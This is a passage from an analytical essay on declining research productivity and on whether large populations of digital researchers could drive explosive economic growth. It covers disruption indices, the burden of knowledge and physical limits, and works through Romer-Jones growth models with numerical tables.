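Another objection would apply even if the records were perfect. As the literature grows, authors cite more papers. If X had cited twenty papers instead of two, later authors would be more likely to cite at least one of them, which would lower X's score however original it was. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued in 2025 that this "citation inflation" should lower the average score over time, and that disruptiveness may have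 increased between 2005 and 2015. But their data start in 1995, after most of the decline that Park and colleagues describe.

### More than a hundred studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 105 studies of the question, which the original team and two colleagues had collected by early 2026. The large majority report a decline. The exceptions include fetal surgery, where disruption has been rising, and AI research after 2014.

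Many of the studies rely on the same data, so they are not fully independent. Twenty use the Microsoft Academic Graph database, and seven more use SciSciNet, which is derived from it. Any gaps in Microsoft Academic Graph could affect all 27.

Studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. One analyzed the text of US patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Others found declines in cars, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Some of these studies may have a version of the missing-reference problem. For example, the first phones in a dataset have few earlier phones to resemble, so they may score highly even if later ones are just as inventive. If woodblock prints show the same decline, its cause is unlikely to be specific to modern science.

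Curry and Waltman, who work at an institute that studies research, wrote in September 2026 that the exchange in *Nature* had not settled the debate. They partly blamed Web of Science, whose owners did not let the original authors share its data.

The inventory's most useful result on insights per scientist is a count of highly disruptive papers. In a study of 41 million papers, Li and co-authors found that this number stayed about the same, while the share of papers with a positive disruption index fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. If missing references inflated the early figures, the number of highly disruptive papers may have risen.

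The number of American researchers alone rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, so a steady number of highly disruptive papers means far fewer per researcher. Even if the number of such papers had doubled or tripled, the number per researcher would have fallen. This is the best support in the citation data for Vinding's wording, though the index depends on what scientists notice as well as what they discover. Johan Chu and James Evans found that researchers have more trouble recognizing innovative work as their field publishes more papers, according to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021). Some original papers may go unnoticed because researchers have too much to read.

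### Is constant progress normal?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that constant progress from an exponentially growing number of scientists should be the "null hypothesis", the assumption to hold until something disproves it.

He imagines that psychology began with ten people who made ten discoveries in one generation, each deserving a page in an introductory textbook. There are now about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, but nobody expects them to make a hundred thousand such discoveries in the next generation.

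Alexander finds the same pattern in ancient Greek science and in marathon running. By his rough estimate, the ancient Greek world had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet Greeks measured the Earth, proposed that it circles the sun and developed Euclidean geometry. He doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many discoveries of that importance. The number of annual marathons has grown from two in 1900 to over 800 today, and the world population is five times as large, but records have improved at a steady or slowing pace.

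If he is right, the fall in insights per scientist doesn't mean something has recently gone wrong with science. Poor funding rules or badly run universities can't explain why marathon runners show the same pattern. The fall also doesn't show that a field is nearly exhausted. In Alexander's example, discoveries per psychologist would have started to fall as soon as the founders had more than ten successors, when most of psychology's discoveries were still to come. Vinding could have made his remark about insights per human a century ago, when it would have been a poor guide to how much was left to discover.

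But Alexander's examples show only that discoveries grow more slowly than the number of scientists, not that the number of discoveries stays constant. If discoveries grew with the square root of the number of psychologists, a hundred thousand psychologists would make a thousand great discoveries per generation, a hundred times as many as the founders did. The difference is crucial for digital people, because a millionfold increase in researchers would produce a thousandfold increase in discoveries under the square-root rule, but no increase if discoveries are constant regardless of effort.

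Some of his measures also have an upper limit. An introductory textbook can't become a thousand times longer, and only one runner can hold the marathon record. Like the Nobel Prize, these measures would show roughly constant achievement even if the number of outstanding results had multiplied.

Alexander admits that calling the pattern normal doesn't explain it. He thinks the most likely cause is that early researchers make the easiest discoveries, since the alternatives he considers can't explain a decline that goes back to Athens. This is hard to test historically because research effort has always grown over time. Progress may be constant because each discovery takes more researchers than the last, or because discoveries have to wait for one another, in which case extra researchers would make little difference.

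When Alexander made this argument at a conference on the work of Bloom and colleagues, someone asked him whether science would stagnate once the world ran out of people to train as scientists. He replied that predictions that a long trend will end have a poor record, and that AI researchers expected machines to take over research within decades. He treated automated researchers as a way to keep progress at its usual pace, and did not consider what would happen if they increased research effort much faster than that pace required.

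## Why each researcher finds less, and whether the easy insights are gone

Alexander's best guess, that early researchers make the easiest discoveries, is close to the second premise of Vinding's argument. But research can get harder in different ways, and they have different implications for what digital people could still find:

- Exhaustion: useful insights are finite in number, and people have already found most of them.
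- Rising cost: useful insights never run out, but each takes more work than the last.
- Worse searching: affordable insights remain, but researchers and their institutions have become worse at finding them.

Enough extra researchers could make up for the decline if insights have become harder to find, but not if they have run out. If people have become worse at searching, digital people might do much better than human researchers, as long as they don't inherit the same problems. All three explanations could be partly true, and the mix could differ between fields.

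### Technologies near their physical limits

The best evidence for exhaustion comes from physics. Vinding notes that electric pumps and motors are already about 90 percent efficient, and that the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of sunlight into electricity. Further research can therefore increase the work motors do with the same electricity by at most about 11 percent, and can make solar panels at most two and a half times as efficient as the best ones today.

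In his later essay and the discussion under it, Vinding adds limits on communication and computing. Messages have crossed the Earth at the speed of light for many decades, and no discovery will make them faster. Silicon transistors can't be smaller than an atom, and they will probably stop shrinking well before they reach that size, because electrons leak through very thin barriers.

Vinding draws on the economist Robert Gordon, who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that many of the great innovations between 1870 and 1970 can't be repeated. For example, a city can replace its horses with motor vehicles only once. Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* makes a related argument that the American economy had used up much of its easy sources of growth.

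Vinding argues that growth depends on improving many tools together, since making even a pencil takes tools from many industries. A few mature technologies wouldn't stop an economy from growing, but as more tools reach their limits, they increasingly hold back the rest. If half the cost of a product comes from processes that can't improve, making the other half free would only halve the price.

Vinding also expects growth to slow long before technology reaches its final limits. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, while its growth rate has fallen from over 5 percent to around 3 percent. He says that three doublings had always brought faster growth before, and he treats the slowdown as weak evidence that the long era of rising growth rates is over.

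### Technologies far from their limits

A commenter called the list of near-perfect machines "seriously cherry picked" and answered with a list of inefficient ones:

- When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Current heat pumps deliver about four.
- A typical field turns about 0.1 percent of the solar energy it receives into food, and raising animals is about ten times less efficient.
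- Breaking up rock, as mines do, is only about 1 percent efficient.
- Conventional computing could become about 100,000 times more efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids the energy cost of erasing information, could go much further.

Vinding replied that he had never meant his examples to represent all technologies. He accepted that something might eventually replace silicon chips, but didn't think this possibility outweighed the recent slowdown in computing.

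The commenter's examples show that improvement is possible, but not that it is easy. Rock crushing may still be 1 percent efficient because engineers have found no affordable way to do better. The list is good evidence that possible improvements have not generally run out, but they could still be getting much harder to achieve.

Efficiency also measures only how well a machine does a fixed job, and some of the largest gains come from doing the job differently. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, gives the example of farmers who once relied on bird droppings from the Guano Islands for fertilizer. Artificial fertilizer, rather than better guano mining, solved food shortages. Someone who studied only guano would have seen progress run out just before the biggest advance. Kenny also lists technologies that still seem to be improving exponentially, including optical fiber, LED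 lighting and batteries.

Physical limits may also be too distant to prevent a growth explosion. Vinding estimates that growth at current rates could continue for at most a couple of thousand years, and perhaps only a few hundred. But if the world economy achieved 200 years of 3 percent growth in 20 years, it would grow by about 34 percent a year, above the threshold for explosive growth. So even his lower estimate would allow explosive growth for a couple of decades.

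### Combining old ideas

Another argument against the view that ideas are running out is that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones, as the economists Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman emphasized in the 1990s. If so, researchers can combine each discovery with all the earlier ones, and the number of possible ideas grows as they find more.

That number quickly becomes enormous. If a mixture can include or leave out each of 300 ingredients, there are about 10^90 possible mixtures, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are presumably useless, so growth depends on how good the best ones are.

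In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones works out when combinations can sustain growth. Jones, who also coauthored the study by Bloom and colleagues, builds on a model by Samuel Kortum in which finding an idea is like drawing a random number and the state of technology depends on the highest number drawn so far.

Kortum's model produces steady exponential growth only with a Pareto distribution, in which exceptionally good ideas are fairly common. Under many other distributions, such ideas are so rare that growth slows even if the number of draws rises exponentially. Jones proves that growth can continue under these distributions if the number of draws rises as fast as the number of possible combinations.

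An example shows why. Under one standard distribution of this kind, the best of N draws is roughly the natural logarithm of N:

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousand | 7 |
| 20 | about a million | 14 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 28 |

Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does technology.

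But someone has to find the best recipe. If researchers could only test recipes one by one, going from a quality of 14 to 28 would take a million times as many tests. A millionfold increase in digital researchers could achieve that doubling, but the next doubling would take a trillion times as many tests again. Real researchers use theory and experience to rule out most combinations without testing them, so the effort needed for progress depends on how well they can guess which ones will work.

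Recombination therefore makes it unlikely that useful ideas are running out, but it doesn't make them easy to find. Knowing many ingredients helps researchers find them, but this becomes harder as the number of ingredients grows.

### The burden of knowledge

Even if good ideas were as common as ever, research could get harder because newcomers have more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study longer, which leaves less time for research, or specialize more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on colleagues.

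He looked for both responses in US patent records, mostly from 1975 to 1999, and used a public website to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. Three things changed over the period:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely, each decade, to switch fields between one patent and the next.

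He then compared fields. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them came from larger teams and more specialized inventors. But the average age at first invention hardly varied between fields, and was 29 in 31 of 36 categories.

This is surprising if deeper fields take longer to learn. Jones argues that few people would choose a field that required extra years of study for the same lifetime income, so people in deeper fields learn a smaller part of the subject instead.

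In simplified form, his model multiplies three factors:

ideas per researcher = opportunities × elbow room × breadth

Opportunities measure how readily the field still yields new ideas. Elbow room shrinks as more people enter the same specialty and duplicate each other's work. Breadth is the share of the field's knowledge that a researcher has learned.

Suppose everything known in a field fills ten textbooks, and each newcomer learns five of them. Two people can cover the field between them. A generation later the field fills thirty textbooks, and newcomers study longer and learn ten. They know twice as much as their predecessors but only a third of the field, so a project that draws on the whole field needs three of them.

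In Jones's model, falling breadth of expertise and falling opportunities have the same effect on long-run growth, so growth statistics alone can't distinguish them. Jones concludes that the burden of knowledge could make ideas seem to be running out when they aren't, or could slow growth further if they are.

How much digital people could help depends heavily on which explanation is right. If few opportunities remain, a copy of a trained physicist has the same poor prospects as the original. If training is the bottleneck, copying her saves most of the training time, because one person studies and a million copies benefit. She could also study faster, finishing ten years of study in about five weeks at a hundred times human speed.

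Copying wouldn't remove the burden completely. A digital person with a human memory could master only part of a deep field, so large projects would still need teams. Kenny notes that Ernest Rutherford was the sole author of his 1911 paper on the atomic nucleus, while the two papers announcing the Higgs particle had about 2,000 authors between them. People can't talk or read much faster than they used to, and the average person struggles to keep in touch with more than about 200 others. Digital people running at the same high speed could talk to each other faster, but 2,000 of them would still need to coordinate.

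### How much does the burden explain?

*Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2010) finds that innovators are productive over a shrinking part of their lives. An earlier version, quoted by the essayist Gwern in *Scientific stagnation*, estimates that great minds typically became active in research at age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by the end. Those who started later did not make up for the lost years by producing more in later life.

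The delay alone explains little of the fall in research productivity. If a career lasts until 60, starting eight years later shortens it by about a fifth. The same version estimates that a typical American research worker in 2000 added only about 30 percent as much to productivity as one in 1900, even in absolute terms. The delay matters more if people are most inventive when young, but most of the fall must still have other causes. Narrower expertise may be one, though Jones's patent data don't show how much it reduces output.

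Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, doubts that the burden explains much. He argues that new theories can make old knowledge unnecessary. Medieval astronomers spent years learning a system that placed the Earth at the center and added small loops to the planets' orbits to make the predictions fit. After Copernicus put the Sun at the center, astronomers could improve his model without learning the old one.

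Tabarrok also argues that tools let people use knowledge they don't have. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Generative AI may be another such tool. According to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), it is changing how researchers cope with the growth of knowledge.

The history of physics supports both Jones and Tabarrok. In the early twentieth century, while quantum mechanics was transforming the field, physicists finished their training earlier and made great discoveries younger. Gwern quotes a study of Nobel laureates in which the share of physics laureates who did their prizewinning work by age 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923. By 2000 that share was close to zero. A new theory does seem to have reduced the burden of knowledge, as Tabarrok would expect, but the effect was temporary.

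Tabarrok instead blames the decay of academic institutions. In his view, grant reviewers favor a fixed group of ageing researchers and reward safe, labor-intensive projects, so researchers become older and more specialized and work in larger teams. This may be true of universities, but Jones found that teams grew in all 36 technology categories, and in companies and governments as well as other organizations. Academic funding can't easily explain why teams of corporate inventors grew too.

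### Duplication, funding and age

Duplicated work is the cause that digital people seem least likely to escape. A thousand copies of one chemist would share her training, habits and blind spots, and would probably try many of the same experiments if left alone. An employer could give them different problems, or copy a thousand different chemists, but still only so many could usefully work at once.

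Funding would also stay risk-averse after the switch to digital people if the same organizations paid for the computers. Kenny, like Tabarrok, lists growing aversion to risk among the likely causes of slower innovation. Cheap copies might help, because if a digital researcher cost a hundredth as much as a human one, the budget for one safe project could pay for a hundred risky ones. But this would work only if funders were willing to let most of them fail.

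An ageing workforce is easier to avoid. According to *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017), the share of principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, who were 36 or younger fell from close to 18 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent by 2010. The burden of knowledge causes some of this ageing, because scientists who train for longer start later.

Older scientists seem to do less original work. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical papers, finds that the quality of a scientist's research declines steadily over a career. The decline is easy to miss because less able scientists tend to leave early, so those still publishing late in life were better to begin with. Because young scientists include those who will soon leave, they are less able on average, which is a drawback of giving them a larger share of funding.

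An employer of digital people could save a copy of a scientist at her most creative and start new copies from it whenever needed. But the saved copy would know nothing discovered after it was saved, so each new copy would have to catch up. The faster a field advanced, the sooner the saved copy would go out of date.

Some research goes into replacing obsolete technologies, and digital people would have to do this work too. Kenny cites a study of American wheat that found no decline in research productivity once it allowed for obsolescence and for the decades that new varieties take to spread. This is more encouraging than the decline Bloom and colleagues found, but Kenny points out that, taken to their limits, models that include obsolescence imply that a constant research effort would eventually go entirely into replacing old technologies, leaving none for growth.

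### Why the past can't reveal the ceiling

Copying digital people could remove some probable causes of the decline in research productivity, such as long training and falling average ability. If these causes explained the whole decline, easy insights might be as plentiful as ever. But even if the decline came entirely from discoveries getting harder to make, it would not show how close researchers are to running out of them.

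Suppose a technology starts at level 1, and 1,000 researchers improve it by 2 percent a year. Under a rising-difficulty rule, keeping up that pace takes twice as many researchers each time the level doubles, however high the level gets. Under an exhaustion rule, the level can never exceed 100, and each researcher also contributes less as it nears that ceiling, in proportion to the room left. At level 50, about half the room is gone, so 2 percent growth takes about twice as many researchers as under the rising-difficulty rule.

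| Level of technology | Researchers needed if costs rise without end | Researchers needed with a ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| 8 (today) | 8,000 | 8,600 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 18,900 |
| 32 | 32,000 | 46,600 |
| 64 | 64,000 | 176,000 |
| 99 | 99,000 | 9,800,000 |
| 128 | 128,000 | impossible |

At today's level of 8, the two rules differ by only about 8 percent, and no one measures research effort that precisely. Estimates of the fall in research productivity for computer chips alone range from 8-fold to 347-fold. The rules differ greatly only at levels technology has not yet reached.

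Even a much closer ceiling would be hard to detect. If it were at level 20, only two and a half times today's level, 2 percent growth would now take about 12,700 researchers. Without a ceiling, the number would be the same today if each doubling of technology multiplied the researchers required by 2.33, and the two requirements would never have differed by more than about 15 percent up to now. But at the next doubling, 2 percent growth would take 76,000 researchers with the ceiling and 29,500 without it.

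The best warning of a ceiling would be a steepening decline in research productivity, in which each doubling of technology raises the amount of research needed for further progress by a larger factor than the last. The US figures show no clear steepening, since most of the fall after the 1960s had happened by the 1980s. This is only weak evidence against a nearby ceiling, because changes in researchers' ability and in the accuracy of growth statistics could hide a steepening.

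Individual technologies level off, but an economy can keep growing if new ones take their place. Gwern thinks this pattern of S-shaped curves is one of the most plausible reasons to doubt runaway progress. He adds that full AI might start a new curve, because it could differ from human minds, which have barely changed in 1,500 years. The historical record is therefore a better guide to the prospects of digital people than to those of automated researchers.

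The decline in research productivity supports only the weak form of the second premise, that each insight takes more effort than the last. We can use it to estimate roughly how much effort the next doubling of technology will take, but it is little evidence of how many more doublings are possible.

A distant ceiling would mostly limit how long explosive growth could last. In the example with a ceiling at 100, technology growing 2 percent a year would take about a century to go from level 8 to level 64, where the shortage of remaining insights becomes severe. If digital people raised growth to 40 percent a year and kept it there, technology would reach level 64 in about six years.

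## How growth depends on the number of researchers

The fall in research productivity shows roughly how much research the next doubling of technology will take. If digital people did that research, the result would also depend on how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once and how much it slows as technology advances. The growth models that Karnofsky relies on include a number for each effect.

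### Romer's model and Jones's objection

In Robert Solow's 1956 model of growth, technology improves for reasons outside the model, whereas in Paul Romer's 1990 model it improves through deliberate research. Romer's model relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A tractor can plow only one field at a time, but every tractor factory can use the same improved design. One discovery can therefore raise output throughout an economy, however large.

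Romer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers:

growth rate = θ × R

R is the number of effective researchers, and θ (theta) is their research productivity, which is assumed to be constant. If it really were constant, a thirtyfold increase in researchers would turn 1 percent growth into lasting explosive growth.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the historical record doesn't fit. As Bloom and colleagues explain, growth in American output per person has been fairly stable since 1870, while research effort has risen enormously. Jones therefore let research productivity fall as technology improves:

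growth rate = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, set to 1 at the start. The difficulty exponent, β (beta), determines how fast research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves research productivity, as in the earlier example of a jump from 1,000 to 20,000 researchers. If β is 3, each doubling cuts research productivity to an eighth.

The crowding exponent, λ (lambda), determines how much a larger research force speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only about 41 percent. Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

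Multiplying the growth rate by A gives the absolute amount by which technology improves each year:

yearly improvement = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the yearly improvement stays the same if β is 1. If β is between 0 and 1, the improvement gets larger every year but shrinks as a percentage of the total. The improvement gets smaller in absolute terms only if β is above 1. This is why transistors per researcher could rise enormously while research productivity in chips fell.

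Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out when technology can accelerate without additional researchers. This requires β to be below 0, which means each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. If β is above 0, growth fades unless the number of researchers rises. They note that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put β above 0.

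### Growth in the long run

For technology to grow at a constant rate in Jones's model, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If researchers increase by n percent a year, R^λ grows by about λ × n percent. If technology grows by g percent a year, the difficulty of research, A^β, grows by about β × g percent. The two cancel out when λ × n = β × g, so:

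long-run growth rate = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If λ is 1 and β is 3, the return is a third, and technology grows by 1 percent a year as long as the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year.

Only the growth rate of the number of researchers appears in this formula, not the number itself. A country that permanently doubles the share of its workers in research will grow faster for a while and have better technology forever, but its growth rate will eventually return to what it was. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result in a model that also includes saving and investment. More efficient research or higher research spending raises the level of output, while long-run growth depends on population growth and on exponents like λ and β.

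The share of people who work in research can't rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If both grew by 1 percent a year, technology growth would settle at a third of 1 percent a year. If both stopped growing, technology growth would fall toward zero. Without digital people, even today's growth is therefore unlikely to continue indefinitely.

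To sustain explosive growth in technology of 30 percent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3, the number of researchers would have to more than double every year, since 1.3³ is about 2.2. Digital people might multiply that fast if rising output kept paying for more of them, but a single large batch would not be enough to sustain this growth.

### A hundredfold increase in researchers

Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year when digital people suddenly multiply the number of researchers by 100, where it then stays. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth immediately jumps to 100 percent a year. It then falls as technology improves:

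growth rate = 100% × A^(−3)

The cube of A grows three times as fast as A itself, in percentage terms. Its growth rate is therefore 300 percent divided by A³, which means that A³ increases by exactly 3 every year. After t years:

A³ = 1 + 3t

| Time since the increase | Level of technology | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.59 | 25% |
| 3 years | 2.15 | 10% |
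| 10 years | 3.14 | 3.2% |
| 33 years | 4.64 | 1% |
| 100 years | 6.70 | 0.3% |

After 33 years, research has become 100 times harder, which cancels the effect of the additional researchers and brings growth back to 1 percent. Technology is then about 4.6 times as good as at the start (the cube root of 100). At a steady 1 percent a year, the same progress would have taken about 150 years. If the original researchers had carried on alone, technology would have improved by only 26 percent in those 33 years, and its growth rate would have halved.

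If the number of researchers had been growing by 3 percent a year before the jump and kept doing so afterwards, growth would level off at 1 percent instead of falling below it. Technology would end up about 4.6 times as good as it would have been without the jump.

A larger jump doesn't make rapid growth last much longer. If β is 3 and the number of researchers stays constant after the jump, the growth rate t years later is below 1/(3t), however many researchers there are. It is below 33 percent after one year and below 3.3 percent after ten. So no single increase in researchers can keep technology growing by more than 30 percent a year for longer than about 13 months.

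A larger jump in the number of researchers brings more progress at first. With a millionfold increase, technology would become 31 times as good in the first year and 100 times as good by the time growth returned to 1 percent. Real laboratories could not work that fast because experiments take time, but the calculation shows how much a short burst could achieve if research needed only researchers.

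Vinding is therefore right that adding digital people might not bring lasting explosive growth, if he means adding them once. Karnofsky's argument for a burst still holds, although a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up growth less than one might expect. Technology would take about two and a half years to double, then about eighteen more to double again.

### Why chips look harder than they are

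The fall in research productivity depends on both how quickly research gets harder and how much technology has improved. So although research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the US economy as a whole, chip research isn't necessarily getting harder faster than research in general.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period, which is about four halvings. Dividing four halvings by 21 doublings gives a β of about 0.2.

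Bloom and colleagues get the same figure by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity, about 7 percent, by the yearly growth in transistors, about 35 percent. For the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while technology, measured by total factor productivity, grew by about 1.5 percent, so the same division gives a β of more than 3. Their 2017 working paper puts it at 3.4, and the published version at 3.1.

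The table gives their estimates for several cases and, assuming λ is 1, the increase in researchers needed to keep growth the same after technology doubles.

| | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Researchers needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Publicly traded companies | about 10% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Whole US economy | about 5% | 3.1 to 3.4 | 9 to 11 times |
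| Corn yields | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

The range for corn depends on which research is counted. For cotton, one of the two measures gives a negative β, which would mean that research became easier.

By this standard, chips are the easiest case in the table. Bloom and colleagues think research productivity fell so fast in chips because companies expanded chip research faster than any other kind. Better chips are useful in so many products that it was worth hiring more researchers even as each contributed less.

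The chip figure also shows the danger of assuming that β stays constant. If companies multiplied the number of chip researchers by 100, a β of 0.2 would let the number of transistors per chip rise ten-billion-fold before growth returned to its usual rate. On a flat chip, each transistor would then have to be smaller than an atom. Either β would rise well before that, or engineers would need to build computers differently.

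The figure for the whole economy is more relevant to a population of digital people large enough to work on everything. It implies that research becomes about nine to eleven times harder each time technology doubles. Ideas would still be far from exhausted, since a thousandfold increase in researchers would be enough for about three doublings before growth returned to its starting rate.

### How well the data determine the exponents

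In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examine the US data that Bloom and colleagues used. They find that these data give a much better estimate of the return to research, λ/β, than of λ or β separately.

The simplest estimate of the return divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, technology grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives a return of 0.27. A more careful statistical model gives about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, if λ is positive. Both figures are a little below the published estimate of 0.32.

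Estimating the exponents separately is much harder, because economists would need periods when research effort rose but technology didn't, or the reverse. In the United States, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data therefore contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. Their best estimates are 5.42 for β and 1.33 for λ, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8.

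They can't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on growth. They conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American productivity growth must have other reasons for believing it. This seriously weakens Bloom and colleagues' evidence, because if researchers weren't causing the growth, we learn little about how hard ideas are to find by dividing growth by the number of researchers.

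There are other reasons to think growth depends on the number of researchers, though none gives a precise λ for the economy. It is hard to see how chips would have improved without chip engineers. Fort and colleagues found that in the 2010s, companies that spent 10 percent more on research had about 4.8 percent more patents. A λ of roughly 0.5 would produce that difference if the spending caused the patents.

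Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is a cleaner test because the amount of testing its developers did was not rising in step with its efficiency. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of about 0.4 and find a statistically significant effect of research effort. They warn that the developers may have put in more effort when progress looked promising, which could distort the result.

Estimates in the wider literature also vary. The earlier estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) include values from 0.10 to 0.85 for the effect of research effort, and many are based on patents. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of many studies that found strongly diminishing returns to adding researchers. These results suggest that λ is below 1, the value Bloom and colleagues assume for simplicity.

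A lower λ can leave the return to research unchanged. If extra researchers contributed less to past growth than economists assumed, part of the apparent increase in difficulty was really crowding, so β must be lower too. The next table shows three pairs of exponents with the same return of one third. All three fit a history in which the number of researchers grew by 3 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, but they imply very different effects from a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers.

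| λ | β | Growth right after the increase | Years until growth is back at 1% | Technology by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 33 | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 60 | 4.6 times |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 91 | 4.6 times |

Technology improves by the same amount in each case, but growth explodes only when λ is 1, and then only briefly. When λ is 0.5, growth never exceeds 10 percent. The models Karnofsky uses do include the decline in research productivity, as he says. But the past decline mostly affects how much a given increase in researchers would improve technology, and has much less effect on the speed of that improvement.

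The return to research is uncertain, because economists may have mismeasured researchers and technology. If Ekerdt and Wu are right about the falling ability of researchers, research productivity fell fourfold between the 1960s and the 2000s instead of eightfold. That is two halvings instead of three, which would lower β from about 3 to about 2, again with λ at 1. A hundredfold increase in researchers of constant ability would then make technology 10 times as good, instead of 4.6 times, before growth returned to 1 percent.

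Erdil and colleagues point out that some of the measured growth in productivity may have come from better use of workers and machines rather than from research. If so, the return to research is lower than estimated, and digital people would achieve less.

### Sudden increases in research

American research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes more than a century. Copying digital people might produce the same increase in months. Economists would then be applying exponents estimated from slow growth to an event unlike any in their data.

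The crowding exponent is the more likely of the two to change. Bloom and colleagues say that duplication and a shortage of talent could well reduce the benefit of doubling research in a single year, but that these problems should be milder when research expands gradually. Gradual growth gives researchers time to train, set up new laboratories and spread into new fields. Copying trained scientists would avoid the shortage of talent but not the duplication.

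Bloom and colleagues mention work by Michael Kremer in which λ could be above 1, because researchers benefit from having more colleagues to exchange ideas with. Counting on this would be optimistic, because studies of human research often find diminishing returns.

The difficulty exponent, β, could change too. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that such exponents stay constant, and they point out that growth can accelerate temporarily. A lighter burden of knowledge might lower β for digital people, while physical limits might raise it.

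Growth may also fade less smoothly than in the hundredfold example. Le Van and colleagues study a model in which some knowledge becomes obsolete in every period. If discoveries get hard enough as knowledge accumulates, new ideas can fail to replace the obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge then shrinks until discoveries become easier again, and the cycle repeats. They call the numbers behind their more complex cycles a theoretical stress test, so the model is a reason to be cautious about smooth forecasts but doesn't predict that growth will cycle.

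Of these uncertainties, crowding most affects how many digital people a growth explosion would require. If technology is growing by 1 percent a year and λ is 1, a thirtyfold increase in researchers would raise growth to 30 percent, at least briefly. If λ is 0.5, it would take a 900-fold increase, and if λ is 0.25, an 810,000-fold increase.

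## Whether a growing population of digital people would make growth accelerate

A single batch of digital people, however large, would speed up technological progress only temporarily, because research keeps getting harder. Karnofsky's forecast relies on a digital population that keeps growing. A richer economy could afford more digital people, who would make it richer still. Economists have studied a similar loop in the distant past, in which greater wealth led to more children.

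### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves technology faster, because it has more ideas and everyone can use each of them. The second, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that the available technology limits how large the population can be. When people learned to grow more food, they raised more children until food was scarce again.

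Suppose every million people have enough ideas in a century to raise food production by 1 percent. A population of 5 million then grows by 5 percent a century, and a population of 50 million by 50 percent. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so growth keeps accelerating.

World population has followed this pattern loosely. The growth rates below are calculated from population estimates in DeLong (1998).

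| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

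The early figures are very uncertain. In a 2021 summary of his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1500 and sped up only afterwards. Many economists explain the speed-up by a single change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift to production methods that needed less land. Davidson notes that these theories give less reason to expect another acceleration.

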